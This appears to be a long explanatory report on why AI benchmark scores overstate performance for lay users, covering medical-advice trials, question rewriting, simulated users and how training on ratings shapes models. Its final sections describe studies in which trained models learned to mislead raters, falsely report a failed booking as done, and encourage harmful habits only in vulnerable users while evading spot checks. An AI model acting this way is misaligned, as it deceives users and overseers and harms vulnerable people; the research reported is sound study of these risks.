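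*ChatBench* also showed that people using a model can be more accurate than the model alone, because they sometimes catch its mistakes. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, people using the chatbot were less accurate than the model alone on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' scores differed from those of people using them by 21 points on average, compared with 10 points when the models could reply freely. A tester who starts from a letter-only score may therefore blame users for a loss caused by the format.

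The same difficulty affects tests of current models. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. A simulated user reworded each of 74 tasks and answered the agent's questions. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, 50% when the simulated user was an expert in the field, and 40% when the user was an older adult with a secondary education.

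Experts lost 19 points too, so most of the drop comes from departing from the benchmark's wording, whoever is asking. Older users lost 10 points more than experts, which could come from what they left out as well as from how the agents treated them. In 11% of the cases that lost points, the agent correctly stopped when the user asked it to, but the automatic checker marked the task as incomplete. The agents could have recovered some of the missing requirements by asking, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had omitted.

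### An omission that depends on the asker

The best recent evidence that current models give different people different information comes from mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote 19 case descriptions, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They kept the symptoms, duration and severity as similar as they could across versions and gave the cases to 41 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

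Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it every time to clinicians and never to patients.

The clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's version was in casual, misspelled English. The models could evidently still identify the disorder from a patient's description, because they recommended the drug in 79% of answers when patients asked specifically about medication. They mostly omitted the drug when patients didn't ask about medication.

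If a tester writes all the questions as a clinician would and checks whether the answers mention the approved drug, the score is 92%. But if 10% of actual users are clinicians, 30% are relatives and 60% are patients (these shares are again invented), only 31% of answers mention the drug. The test overstates the rate for actual users by 61 points, far more than any overstatement in the multiple-choice example, where omissions don't affect the score.

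This is an extreme case that Flathers and colleagues singled out. They deliberately had no answer key, so they measured what the models recommended, not whether it was right. Leaving out a drug can also be sensible. The models recommended two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder in over 80% of answers to clinicians and under 20% of answers to others, but they rated both drugs as poor first choices when asked directly. A patient who hasn't yet tried the standard treatment may lose little by not hearing about them. Leaving out the approved drug for binge eating is harder to excuse, since most of the models gave it the highest possible rating.

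### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run from Oxford, is the largest experiment on the gap between models' test scores and their performance in use. Each of its 1,298 UK participants read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. They decided what kind of care the person needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

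When the models received the full scenario directly, without a user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

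Bean and colleagues also recorded what the models told people. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. About 26 points of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% therefore arose before the participants had the models' answers to interpret, and at least 34 points arose afterwards.

Some of the later loss, which looks like misreading, probably comes from the models' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct, so a participant could read the answer correctly and still choose a wrong condition. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

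The trial can't show how much of the earlier 26 points came from different questions and how much from user-dependent quality. Different questions certainly played a part. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One other case resembles user-dependent quality. Two participants described the bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A small difference in wording, or the randomness in how models generate text, could produce this result without any judgement about the person.

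Comparing participants by education would not settle the matter either, because a less educated participant might leave out more symptoms, write in a way that changes the model's answer, and find the answer harder to interpret, all at once. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to rewrite each participant's messages in a neutral voice with the same facts and send them to the models again.

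The trial took place between August and October 2024, and newer models might do better. Still, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a more recent evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended a check within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, in more than half of true emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted when friends or family played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history. In an older study that the paper describes, doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

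Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for real users. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Models often scored above 80% on conditions where participants using them scored below 20%, and the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. The second was simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios. These differences are a reason to be careful with *PersonaCUABench* and *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, which both use language models to imitate users.

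### When the correction changes a ranking

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know which is better, and a correction that lowers both scores equally doesn't change that. If model A leads model B by $d$ points on the test, A stays ahead in deployment unless its score is overstated by at least $d$ points more than B's. In the SciQ example, GPT-4 led Claude by 1.3 points for the highly educated American and by 5.1 points across the whole mix of users, so the correction strengthened the case for GPT-4.

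The ranking of two models can also reverse between groups of users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, Claude scored 82.2% and GPT-4 81.4% for a highly educated Chinese man, but Claude scored 74.9% and GPT-4 80.4% for a less educated Chinese man. If one model leads by $a$ points in the first group and trails by $b$ points in the second, the two are level overall when the second group's share of users is $a/(a+b)$. Here that is $0.83/(0.83+5.51)$, or 13%. If more than 13% of users were in the less educated group, GPT-4 would be the better choice. Claude's lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance on a test of 817 questions, and adjusting for the mix of users can reverse a lead that small.

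Larger reversals appear in tests that also change the questions. Among the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with the original instructions and seventh with older users, while Grok 4.6 rose from sixth to first. Each model attempted each task only once per type of user, so some of this movement is noise. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 did best of the three models when tested alone and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The conversation figures have margins of about six points, so the new order is uncertain, but Llama 3's eight-point lead from the solo test had disappeared. In *ChatBench*, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b shrank from 25 points to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first. With a gap of 5 points, a buyer might reasonably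 prefer the smaller, cheaper model.

Rankings based on people's preferences can differ even more between groups. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but 52nd on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The votes measure which answers people liked, and models differ in how well they handle each language, so these rankings are weak evidence about correctness.

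In other cases, systems rank almost the same across groups of users. *CompanionBench* (2026) scored 28 systems on emotional support with 500 simulated users and found that the ranking within almost every subgroup closely matched the overall one. The lowest rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order, and the low values came from the smallest subgroups, where chance has the most effect. Some users were harder for all the systems to help.

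The correction is usually too small to matter when the affected group is small or its shortfall is modest. A group with 5% of users and a shortfall of 5 points lowers the average by a quarter of a point, less than the sampling error of most benchmarks. Current frontier models likely have gaps of a few points on routine factual questions, which would rarely change the ranking unless models were almost tied. The correction matters more when the questions are hard enough that the model gets many of them wrong, when answers are open-ended and can omit things, or when one model's gap is much larger than another's. The average can change little even when one group's accuracy falls by 25 points, so the worst-served group's score belongs next to the average even when the ranking stays the same.

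## Building a test from the way ordinary people ask

To estimate how well a model performs in deployment, a tester needs an accuracy figure for each group of users, and each figure is of little use unless the test questions resemble the ones that group would ask. The tester can take such questions from logs of real conversations, rewrite existing test questions, have a language model play the user, or recruit live participants, listed here roughly from least to most expensive.

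### Real conversation logs

The best-known public log, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations from people who let researchers collect their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. It also records each user's country, state and a scrambled form of their internet address. The messages contain the misspellings and omissions that test writers correct. But because each person asks a different question, the log can't show how a model would treat two kinds of user who asked the same thing.

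A log also has no answer key, so someone qualified has to judge each answer. For a vague question, the best response may be a request for more information. If the model does badly, the cause could be a hard question, a missing detail or what the model inferred about the user. The log doesn't record users' education either, so the tester can only group people by how they write, which is also the only information the model has about them.

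Only the first message of each conversation is easy to reuse, since the later ones respond to an older model's answers. WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and were mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A larger version runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in activity late in the period and used only conversations from before September 2024.

Cleaning a conversation log can remove the cases a tester wants. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations. It dropped those that ended in an immediate refusal, mostly because the input was invalid, and those marked as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify. These choices were sensible for a study of how conversations go wrong, but a test of whether answer quality depends on the user would lose many vague questions this way, along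 with any question the model immediately refused to answer.

A log also reflects who visited the site. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring these logs, revealed a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log. Neither log is a good sample of the people who would use, for example, a hospital's chatbot. A company with its own logs can get a better sample from them. For everyone else, public logs are most useful as raw material for test questions and as a check on whether questions from the other sources resemble what people type.

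### Rewriting, and the same-answer check

Rewriting a test question in an ordinary person's voice is meant to change only how it is asked. Failure then shows up as a difference in score between the two versions, which is easy to measure if both ask the same question, but often they don't.

Suppose a log contains the message "my heart keeps fluttering, should i be taking something so i dont get a stroke". A tester who wants an expert version for comparison writes, "A 76-year-old woman with hypertension has atrial fibrillation, confirmed on ECG. Should she start an anticoagulant?" The rewrite adds the patient's age, sex and high blood pressure, a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes), and the heart tracing that confirmed it. It also replaces "something" with "an anticoagulant", a type of drug that hinders clotting.

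These facts change the right answer. Doctors would normally recommend an anticoagulant for the woman in the expert version, but nobody can yet say whether the person who typed the original message needs one, because fluttering has many causes and the next step is a heart tracing. If the answer key is "yes, start an anticoagulant", the tester will mark a model wrong for correctly telling the lay user to get tested, and will record a gap between novices and experts that doesn't exist. A fair novice version would be "im 76 and female, on tablets for high blood pressure. doctor did a heart tracing and says its atrial fibrillation. should i be taking something so i dont get a stroke".

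Before comparing scores, the tester should confirm that both versions of a question have the same correct answer. One way is to list the facts in each version and look for any that appear in only one. Two people who know the subject can then each answer one version, without seeing the other version or the answer key. If their answers differ because the facts differ, the tester should drop the pair or give the novice version its own key.

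The check has to come before the model's results. Discarding pairs because the model answered the two versions differently would remove the effect the test is meant to measure. For a similar reason, a language model shouldn't be the only judge. If it misreads lay wording, it may reject good pairs on which the tested model would also fail.

Even a few bad pairs can matter. Let $A_E$ be the model's accuracy on the expert versions, $A_N$ the share of novice versions that it truly answers correctly, and $c$ the share of pairs in which the correct answer changed but the key didn't. If the model's wrong answers never match the old key by luck, the measured gap is

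$$A_E - (1-c)A_N = (A_E - A_N) + cA_N$$

If a model is 90% accurate on both versions and 5% of the pairs are bad, the test shows a gap of 4.5 points when the true gap is zero. That is probably about as large as the real gap for current frontier models on routine factual questions.

Some of this checking can follow a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) rewrote medical text in styles such as a clinical note and a patient's own words, then used a model to check each rewrite. The questions included whether the rewrite added facts, whether it kept a correct answer correct and a wrong one wrong, and whether it added hedges such as advice to check with a doctor.

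### Two tests of rewritten medical questions

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, used a language model to retell 1,000 cases from US medical exams in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. They sensibly made a new clinician's version instead of using the original, because otherwise any effect of rewriting would look like an effect of voice. A separate model checked that every original fact appeared in each retelling. Three physicians then read 300 of the retellings and flagged no omitted or altered facts.

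Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered every version. Their average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the patient under strain and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphor. In one case, the clinical text read "no hallucinations" while the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinical text, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, but given the patient's words, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, whose defining symptoms include visual hallucinations.

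The same-answer check should cover added facts as well as missing ones, because the retellings did gain facts. Three models judged whether each retelling contained a new detail that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Depending on the judge, between 79% and 94% of the patients' versions did, compared with 23% to 61% of the clinician's. Singh and colleagues then looked at the 106 questions in which both patients' versions stated the age as a number and added at most one relevant detail. The gap there was 6.5 points, with a margin of about four points either way, instead of 9.6, so most of the effect seems to remain under a stricter comparison. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long, and the model that wrote them used a more random setting, so Singh and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to voice. They tested no frontier models.

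Smaller edits make it easier to keep the facts the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to just over 200 patient cases. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedging ("kind of", "maybe") or colourful language ("wow", "really"), inserted exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put whole messages in lower case or capitals. They excluded conditions for which gender matters medically.

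The cases came from two sources, which present the patient differently. In OncQA, a set of cancer cases, the patient's message follows a formal summary of their medical history written by GPT-4. The other set consists of posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions. These posts are informal, but an example that Gourabathina and colleagues print ends with the user's age, sex, weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, more than many people would tell a chatbot. Exam-style cases like those that Singh and colleagues started from describe the patient in the third person, as one doctor would to another. A model's score on a "health benchmark" could come from questions written in any of these styles.

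Gourabathina and colleagues tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all now old. Another model extracted from each reply whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Models' answers vary even when the message is identical, so the researchers also reran the unedited messages and subtracted this variation.

The edits changed the advice about managing at home in 7.3% more cases, on average, than rerunning the same message did. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9%, and capital letters the smallest, at 5.4%. Where clinicians' judgements were available for comparison, the edits also made wrong advice to manage at home about 4 points more common. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a tester who reported only that figure would have missed the shift towards too little care.

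Capital letters and extra spaces reveal little about a person's knowledge, so their effects roughly measure how much a model's advice changes after any edit. After subtracting that baseline, about 7 of the 12.9 points for colourful language may come from the tone, although the margins are wide. In a separate test with about 1,300 exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points on average for the seven edits tried, and extra spaces lowered it as much as typos or a change of gender did. This looks like general fragility, and Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way. The results on gender are stronger evidence that models respond to the person. Even with gender markers removed, advice differed between patients whom a model guessed to be men and those it guessed to be women.

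A tester who compares novice and expert wording should also test a meaningless edit, such as extra spaces, and count only the drop in answer quality beyond what that edit causes.

People with medical training can provide another control. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same three questions about 800 versions of cases, and no student saw two versions of one case. When only gender or style changed, the students' recommendations were more stable than the models', which suggests that the edits mostly left the medical content alone. When GPT-4 turned the cases into conversations or summaries, the students' recommendations changed more than the models', possibly because the new formats hid or played down some details. The students often disagreed with one another, so their answers are better for checking a whole method of rewriting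 than for checking a single pair of versions.

### Users played by a model

A single rewritten question can't test whether a model asks for a missing detail, because that requires a user who replies. Usually, one language model plays the user in a set scenario while the tested model tries to help. The scenario stays fixed, while the wording, the order of the facts and the number of messages vary. The tested model fails if it leaves the task undone or gives a wrong final answer. In the MedPerturb study, for instance, the simulated patients had instructions to use only the facts in their case, answer only the question asked and speak in lay terms.

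Simulated users can mislead by exaggerating the group they represent. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as people of various races, genders, ages and political views. They compared each set of texts with two defaults, one with a topic but no particular person and one with a person but no topic. From the words that distinguish the defaults, they built a scale running from the topic to the person. If $s$ is a set's average position on this scale, its exaggeration score is

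$$\frac{s_{\text{person, topic}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{person}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

The score is 0 if the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic and 1 if it reads like a description of the person that ignores the topic. For example, when GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, it wrote mostly about identity. Exaggeration was worst for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and for nonbinary, conservative and several non-white identities.

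Cheng and colleagues did not test education or expertise, and GPT-4 is an old model, so their result only suggests what might happen with a simulated novice. Still, a prompt like "a person with little schooling asks about their health" combines a broad topic with a group that invites stereotypes. A detailed scenario should help, since exaggeration fell as topics became more specific. A tester can also compare the simulated novice's messages with messages written for no particular person, to check whether the novice's messages are still mainly about the problem.

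Simulated users are also too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with real people. It used 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with 451 people and 31 simulators playing the customer and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return.

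Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates matched people's less well.

Another approach is to train a model to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 344,000 English WildChat conversations to predict the user's next message from a short summary of the user's aim and the conversation so far. They also taught it when to end the conversation, which assistants playing users rarely do. They then gave it maths and programming problems to solve with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the new model did.

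Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. The trained model's messages were more varied, and software that detects AI-written text rated them almost as human as real users' messages. Zhou and colleagues, who tested the same model as a customer, disagree. The model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, put nearly twice as many identifying details in each message as people did, and had a resemblance score of 62, compared with 76 for the best simulator. They think agents do worse with this model because it follows complicated roles poorly.

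Both could be right, since the model learned from open-ended chats, not customer-service calls. But in the maths and programming test, it also passed on somewhat less of the required information than the GPT simulators did and often added its own demands, which would make the tasks harder whoever was asking. Neither study had people attempt those problems with GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether 57% or 75% is closer to the truth. For now, the 17-point difference mainly shows how much a score can depend on the simulator.

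Simulators may do better at ranking models than at predicting their scores. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which rankings based on simulated users closely matched those based on real users in maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators are also cheap enough that testers can use them to search widely for failures, then try to reproduce those failures with people.

### Live participants

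With live participants, the tester sets the task and the participants write their own messages. They forget details and ask follow-up questions that nobody predicted, and the transcripts show whether a failure began with an omitted fact or a bad answer. But the participants are still acting, and someone who has read a description of chest pain has a tidier account of the symptoms than someone who is having them.

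Tests with real people also reveal differences between groups that tests with simulated users miss. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do online-shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers, so simulation was less accurate for the group the agent served worse. On a larger set of tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%.

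The agent may have responded to the dialect, or the two groups may have described the tasks differently. As with the Oxford trial, neutral rewrites of the participants' messages would help tell these explanations apart.

The main drawback of testing with live participants is the number of people needed. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each did four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes, which gives about 160 conversations per group. When success rates are near 50%, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the margin is wider after accounting for the similarity between one person's conversations. To narrow it to 3 points, each group would need about 2,100 conversations. Tests with live participants can therefore detect large gaps, but detecting a gap of a few points will usually take paired rewrites,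 where the same question appears in both voices.

A mixed design is often the best use of a limited budget. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones.

### What a test report should state

A test report should say who wrote the questions and whom they were meant to sound like. "Patient questions" could mean forum posts, exam cases that a model retold in the first person, or messages from paid participants playing a role. If a model rewrote the questions or played the user, the report should name it and print its instructions, since changing only the model that plays the user can move a score by nine points or more. If people took part, the report should say how many there were, how they were recruited, and which languages and levels of education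 they represent.

Testers who rewrite questions should report who checked that both versions had the same correct answer, what the checkers looked for, and how many pairs they dropped or gave a new answer key. They should report the score for each voice separately, alongside the result of a meaningless edit. If they use simulated users, they should also report whether the models ranked in a similar order when people did some of the same tasks.

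A report can describe such a test in a few lines, as in this invented example: "We had GPT-6 Astra rewrite 600 questions written by nurses as a patient with no medical training might ask them. Two doctors, working separately, found that 48 rewrites had a different correct answer, and we removed those pairs. The model scored 91% on the nurses' wording, 90% on the same wording with extra spaces, and 86% on the patients' wording. No patients took part in the test."

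## What ratings from non-experts teach a model

The gap that these tests measure in a finished model may come partly from its training. Developers adjust models toward answers that people rate highly, and people can't always tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that can already answer questions and has it produce two answers to the same prompt. A human rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The first model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters consistently make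 the same mistake, the reward model learns to make it too, and training rewards answers that exploit it.

Developers can also train on reactions from a product's users, such as a thumbs up. This feedback is free, but the person rating the answer is also the person who asked for it.

Suppose a model could give either a correct answer that is hard to follow or a wrong one that sounds right. The table gives invented approval rates.

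| Who rates the answers | Approve the correct answer | Approve the wrong answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters only | 60% | 70% | Wrong answer |
| Experts only | 80% | 20% | Correct answer |
| Half lay, half expert | 70% | 45% | Correct answer |
| 90% lay, 10% expert | 62% | 65% | Wrong answer |

When raters judge answers to prepared questions, the prompt doesn't show who will rate the answer. Training can only follow the average rating, so everyone gets the same answer, and the mix of raters determines whether it is right. When people rate answers to their own questions, a prompt in a lay person's words tends to come with a lay person's rating. Training can then favour the wrong answer for prompts that sound like a novice's and the correct one for prompts that sound like an expert's.

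### When raters approve wrong answers

The best measurement of the first process comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each passage question, the model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on votes from the Arena website and the other on ratings by people who had judged arguments about such questions without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

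Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers about the passages and had three minutes per question. Ten computing and engineering students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

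| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 points |

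The models' correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the second reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than chance.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. When answering questions about passages, these models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that supported the wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test that a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but the raters' tests caught only the untrained model's errors.

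Careless rating doesn't explain the result. Raters spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the others, and between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task, made more errors after the models were trained. The flawed reward is the likely cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models are old and small, with 7 billion parameters, and the raters were fairly skilled. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' ability, so they can't say whether less educated raters would have made things worse. More importantly for whether models change their answers depending on the user, the training questions came from standard datasets and contained no information about who would judge the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead models to fool raters in general,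 but not that a model treats one rater differently from another.

### When a model learns which users reward it

The main evidence for the second process comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users, mostly played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to train another copy of the same model. In each round, the model talked to many users, and each simulated user scored the model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs down. They adjusted the model towards the first set and away from the second, and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

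In the first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. A booking assistant had a tool that always failed, with an error that users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations that resembled therapy, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling, and the model learned to encourage the habits and leave out the harmful consequences. One simulated pharmacist wanted to sell her pharmacy's medicine to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and advised her to restock carefully so that no one would notice. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well in most of the tasks.

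Not every therapy user would realistically want harmful approval, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. Each conversation began with a memory note giving the user's name, age, job, history and character. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users' feedback could reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

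The note did not have to mention gullibility. In follow-up runs, half the users were vulnerable and the researchers changed the cue:

- With no memory note but a revealing first message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the note.
- With no note and an uninformative first message, it struggled to tell the two kinds of user apart from one message but managed easily with two.
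- With identical opening messages, only the later conversation could reveal the difference. The model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.
- With a note that differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to give harmful advice to those who liked red.

The last result matters most for user-dependent answer quality. A model can learn to give some users worse answers without any notion of a weak judge, as long as some feature of the prompt goes with generous ratings for bad answers. Spelling or schooling could be such a feature.

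How strong must the cue be? Let $p$ be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything in the prompt. Suppose a harmful reply gains $G$ rating points with a vulnerable user and loses $L$ points with anyone else. Training favours the harmful reply when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the gain from targeting a vulnerable user equals the loss from targeting anyone else, targeting is worthwhile only when the user is more than 50% likely to be vulnerable. When 2% of users are vulnerable, a single cue is enough only if it is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A note that nearly calls the user gullible easily meets that threshold, but a misspelled word doesn't. Weak cues can add up over a long conversation, as the two-message result suggests, and a larger gain lowers the threshold. Real products give the model messier information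 than these memory notes, so targeting is likely to be weaker in practice.

All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues say that some of the settings are unrealistic, and explain that training repeatedly on real people's reactions would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that only a small minority of users needs to reward harmful answers for targeting to emerge. That is plausible, but the simulated minority did so far more consistently than real people would. The models were also small, the largest being a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. And the study measured harmful advice, not factual errors. Expecting the same result for factual errors requires assuming that some users reliably reward wrong facts and that their prompts identify them. Neither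 Williams and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tested that with real raters.

### Why averages and spot checks miss a small group

An average rating can't show this problem because the affected users are happy with the answers. If the vulnerable 2% of users raise their ratings by five points on a ten-point scale, the average rises by 0.1, which looks like a small improvement.

Reading random conversations is better, but it takes more of them than most people would expect. If 2% of conversations come from the vulnerable group, the chance that a random sample of $n$ conversations contains none of them is $0.98^n$. That is 82% for ten conversations and 36% for fifty. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a reviewer needs

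$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 conversations. Meeting a member of the group is not the same as seeing the problem, though. If the model misbehaves in only half of the group's conversations, the reviewer needs 299. If the reviewer also approves 70% of the bad answers, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' study did after training on Arena votes, the number is 998. That last step is too pessimistic for blatant cases such as the pharmacist's, but reasonable for subtle errors in technical answers. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models are as easy to mislead as anyone else.

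Catching one bad answer doesn't show a pattern either, since every model makes some mistakes. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions wrongly for most people and 25% for the small group. In a random sample of 1,500 answers, the expected error rate would be 5.4% instead of 5.0%, and chance could move it by about 1.1 points either way. If the reviewer instead took 150 answers from the group and 150 from everyone else, the expected 20-point difference would be much larger than the margin of error of about 8 points.

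Knowing which group to sample is difficult. In the favourite-colour experiment, someone comparing users by age or education would have found no difference. One alternative is to keep a request fixed and change one detail of the memory note at a time. Another is to start from the highest-rated conversations and look for what their users have in common.

### What satisfaction leaves out

Ratings can also rise for good reasons, such as when an answer suits the reader's knowledge. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending each of their 1,270 questions, the students rated their own expertise on a five-step scale from novice to expert. They then saw an ordinary answer and one from a model that had been told their level, in random order and without knowing which was which. Average satisfaction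 was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the answers matched to their level.

In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.3. Ordinary answers scored 3.59. Answers matched to the student's stated expertise scored 4.01, and answers matched to a level guessed from the question and the student's typing rhythm scored 3.98. The guesses worked about as well as the stated levels, but in its standard set-up the system also used ten other questions from the same student as examples, each with the student's rating of their own expertise. Its guesses were less accurate when these examples came from other people.

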